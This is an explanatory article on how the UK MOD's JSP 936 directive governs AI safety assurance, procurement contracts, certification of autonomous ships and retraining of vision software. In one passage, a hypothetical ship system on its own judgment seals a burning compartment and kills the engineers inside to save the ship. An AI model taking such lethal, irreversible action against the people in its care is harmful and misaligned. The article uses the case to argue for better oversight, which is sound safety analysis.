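JSP 936 binds the MOD's staff. Contractors have their own duties under safety law, but most of JSP 936 affects them only through their contracts.

| Subject | What the MOD's staff have to do | When it binds the contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Rate the risk and obtain approval | The decision stays with the MOD |
| Competence | Require suppliers to show suitable people, processes and experience | When the contract demands it |
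| Other companies' software | Require an argument that it has not undermined confidence in the AI | When the contract demands it |
| Standards 00-055 and 00-056 | Demonstrate compliance where appropriate | When the contract cites them, apart from any clauses the MOD has removed |
| Data, algorithms and models | Consider access and ownership (recommended only) | When the contract grants the MOD rights |
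| Monitoring | Check performance throughout use | When the contract includes it |

CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief from an American think tank, reports that the MOD has not yet turned its duties on monitoring and modified models into concrete contract terms. Its standard conditions cover patents, designs and technical documents, and were not written for training data or trained models. An army that signed only the standard conditions could end up with a vehicle but no right to inspect the images used to train its vision software, much as the MOD bought Chinooks without the source code.

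Since April 2026 the Ministry of Defence (MOD) has had a three-month fast lane for buying software and AI. Previously, contracts above £20 million took an average of six and a half years. Three months is enough only if somebody agrees early on what safety evidence is needed. According to the MOD, the two requirements people most often overlook before signing a contract are agreeing which software standard to use and the extent and depth of the safety evidence. It warns that if they skip the second, the evidence is likely to be poor or missing.

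### "Safe to operate itself safely"

The Royal Navy divides safety between two groups. Equipment specialists show that a ship is "safe to operate", while training specialists and the commanding officer make sure that the crew "operate safely". *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, a paper for a 2024 naval engineering conference, compares the first task to a car's annual inspection and the second to a driver's licence. Spayne, a Royal Navy weapon engineer, wrote the paper with Lacey and other colleagues.

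They illustrate the gap with a fire in a ship's machinery space. The ship's software calculates that the engineers inside can neither put out the fire nor escape before it reaches a leaking fuel valve. It seals the compartment and releases a gas that removes the oxygen, which kills the engineers and saves the ship. The valves and the gas system may have worked perfectly, so an equipment inspection would find no fault. The crew made no decision, so their training records are irrelevant. The software's decision needs checking, but equipment specialists have no established way to assess such decisions, and training specialists don't know how to validate the data used to train software.

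Spayne and colleagues therefore propose a further certificate, that the system is "safe to operate itself safely". The ordinary checks on hardware, software and people would continue. Their model has six steps:

1. Prepare the organisation by agreeing terms, high-level needs and governance before buying anything.
2. Map the requirements and everything the system will interact with.
3. Assess known and predicted risks, including whether an operator could regain control.
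4. Decide whether to continue, and whether the system needs autonomy at all.
5. Monitor development, training and use.
6. Plan for disposal and emergency withdrawal, including what happens to the data.

A new system would receive interim accreditation for a particular environment. Monitoring results would feed back into the map of requirements. If the system was consistently safe over extensive use, it would receive full accreditation, which the authorities could withdraw at any time.

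The proposal identifies a real gap, but a new certificate would fill it only if the people granting it understood machine learning. The model also sets no figure for "extensive" use. It is hard to reconcile with the paper's recommendation that navies should ideally keep autonomy for emergencies, such as when an operator is incapacitated, because a mode that a ship uses twice a year will not build up an extensive record. Exercises could provide more experience, but the crew would have to stage convincing emergencies.

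In 2024 the researchers were still validating the model through interviews with commanders, developers and other specialists. *Operating itself safely* (Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, 2025) describes the concept at greater length, and Cranfield University's *Safe to operate itself safely* gives June 2026 as the project's end date. Interviews can establish whether the people who would use the model find it workable, but a trial on real vessels would be needed to test whether it can distinguish safe vessels from unsafe ones. No such trial appears to be public.

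### An update every three weeks

Suppose the depot vehicle's maker retrains the vision software every three weeks on new images from the yard. Some of the evidence is unaffected:

| Evidence | Its value after the update |
|---|---|
| Brake tests and circuit analysis | Unchanged, if the brakes and the load are the same |
| Calculation that 15 metres is enough | Unchanged, if the speed limit is the same |
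| Tests of a separate radar | Unchanged, if the radar and its software are the same |
| Hazard log | Still useful, but the new version may need new entries |
| Recordings of earlier trials | Reusable as test material |
| The old version's detection results | A baseline for comparison |
| The old version's record of use | Partial support at best |

The maker therefore has a strong reason to rest as much of the argument as it can on the brakes and the radar.

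JSP 936 requires tests after an update to cover old behaviour as well as new. One reason is "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses an ability while training on something else. For example, software that trains on snow scenes may get worse at detecting people at night.

Repeating every field trial after each update would be impractical. Supporting a miss rate below 1 per cent would take 299 runs for each of the 36 combinations, or 10,764 in total. With an update every three weeks, the maker would have to complete more than 500 runs a day.

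It could instead play recordings of earlier runs through the new software, which takes minutes. However, the old vehicle braked at 15 metres and stopped about 8 metres from the dummy, so the recording can show that the new version misses the dummy at 15 metres, but not whether it would have detected it at 5. The recordings also lose value with use. If engineers keep only the versions that pass, they gradually select software that suits those recordings. A separate team should therefore hold some recordings back and add new field runs for each update, concentrating on whatever the retraining was most likely to affect.

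If the vehicle kept learning as it drove around the yard, nobody could run these checks before its behaviour changed. The MOD expects a project team using such a system to plan in advance how to control the changes, but a version that does not learn in use is much easier to justify.

The person who owns the risk decides whether to reuse a retrained model, and must first be satisfied that they have enough information to understand the risk. A "material" change to the project's scope or outputs also requires a fresh ethical risk assessment if it could alter the overall risk. The directive does not define "material".

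CSIS proposes to fill this gap by distinguishing routine updates from material ones. Retraining on fresh data from the same conditions would be routine, while a new design or a new environment would be material. Routine updates would go through a quicker process. The RAISO would decide when to retrain, using triggers written into the contract. These triggers might include falling performance or incident reports from operators.

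The quicker path for routine updates is necessary, but the type of change engineers make is a poor guide to how much the system's behaviour has changed. Even retraining on new images from the same yard could produce a version that no longer detects stretcher-bearers. It would be safer to call an update routine only after tests have found no new pattern of misses. The update would also need more than the RAISO's agreement, because only an accountable person may judge that a risk to life is ALARP and tolerable.

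The accountable person would face about 17 updates a year and could not study thousands of results each time. A practical arrangement would be to approve limits in advance, including which parts may change, which tests each version must pass and what result blocks a release. The accountable person would then examine any update outside those limits and review the limits from time to time.

### Whether the MOD can apply the rules

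The MOD has set up much of the necessary organisation. By the time it published *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a progress report on JSP 936, each of its component organisations had nominated a RAISO and its ethics panel had met ten times. These steps do not show whether anyone can tell good evidence from bad. When the MOD issued JSP 936, it had no set competency profiles for specialist AI roles.

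According to CSIS, Parliament's Defence Committee found in 2025 that the MOD was short of AI staff and that AI expertise had limited influence on its purchasing decisions. The consultancy Guidehouse reports that the committee also noted several missed targets in the MOD's digital strategy. Guidehouse itself considers that the MOD has ethical principles and senior leaders responsible for AI, but is still building the capacity to use AI routinely.

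The MOD has a training package on how to buy AI, and its AI Model Arena tests models in realistic missions with varied and hostile inputs. CSIS reports that the arena has not been made permanent and has no defined way to pass its results to the people who monitor systems in service. CSIS also urges the MOD to publish the minimum assurance it expects at each level of risk. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) identified eight areas of difficulty in applying JSP 936, including managing evidence.

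More staff would not solve the whole problem, because parts of the science are missing. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) found that machine learning in safety-critical systems still needs new standards, regulations and testing methods. But a shortage of expertise makes the existing rules much less useful. An official with no training in machine learning could confirm that the depot vehicle's maker had supplied three sets of images, a description of the model and a signed risk assessment, without asking why the dummy always wore orange.
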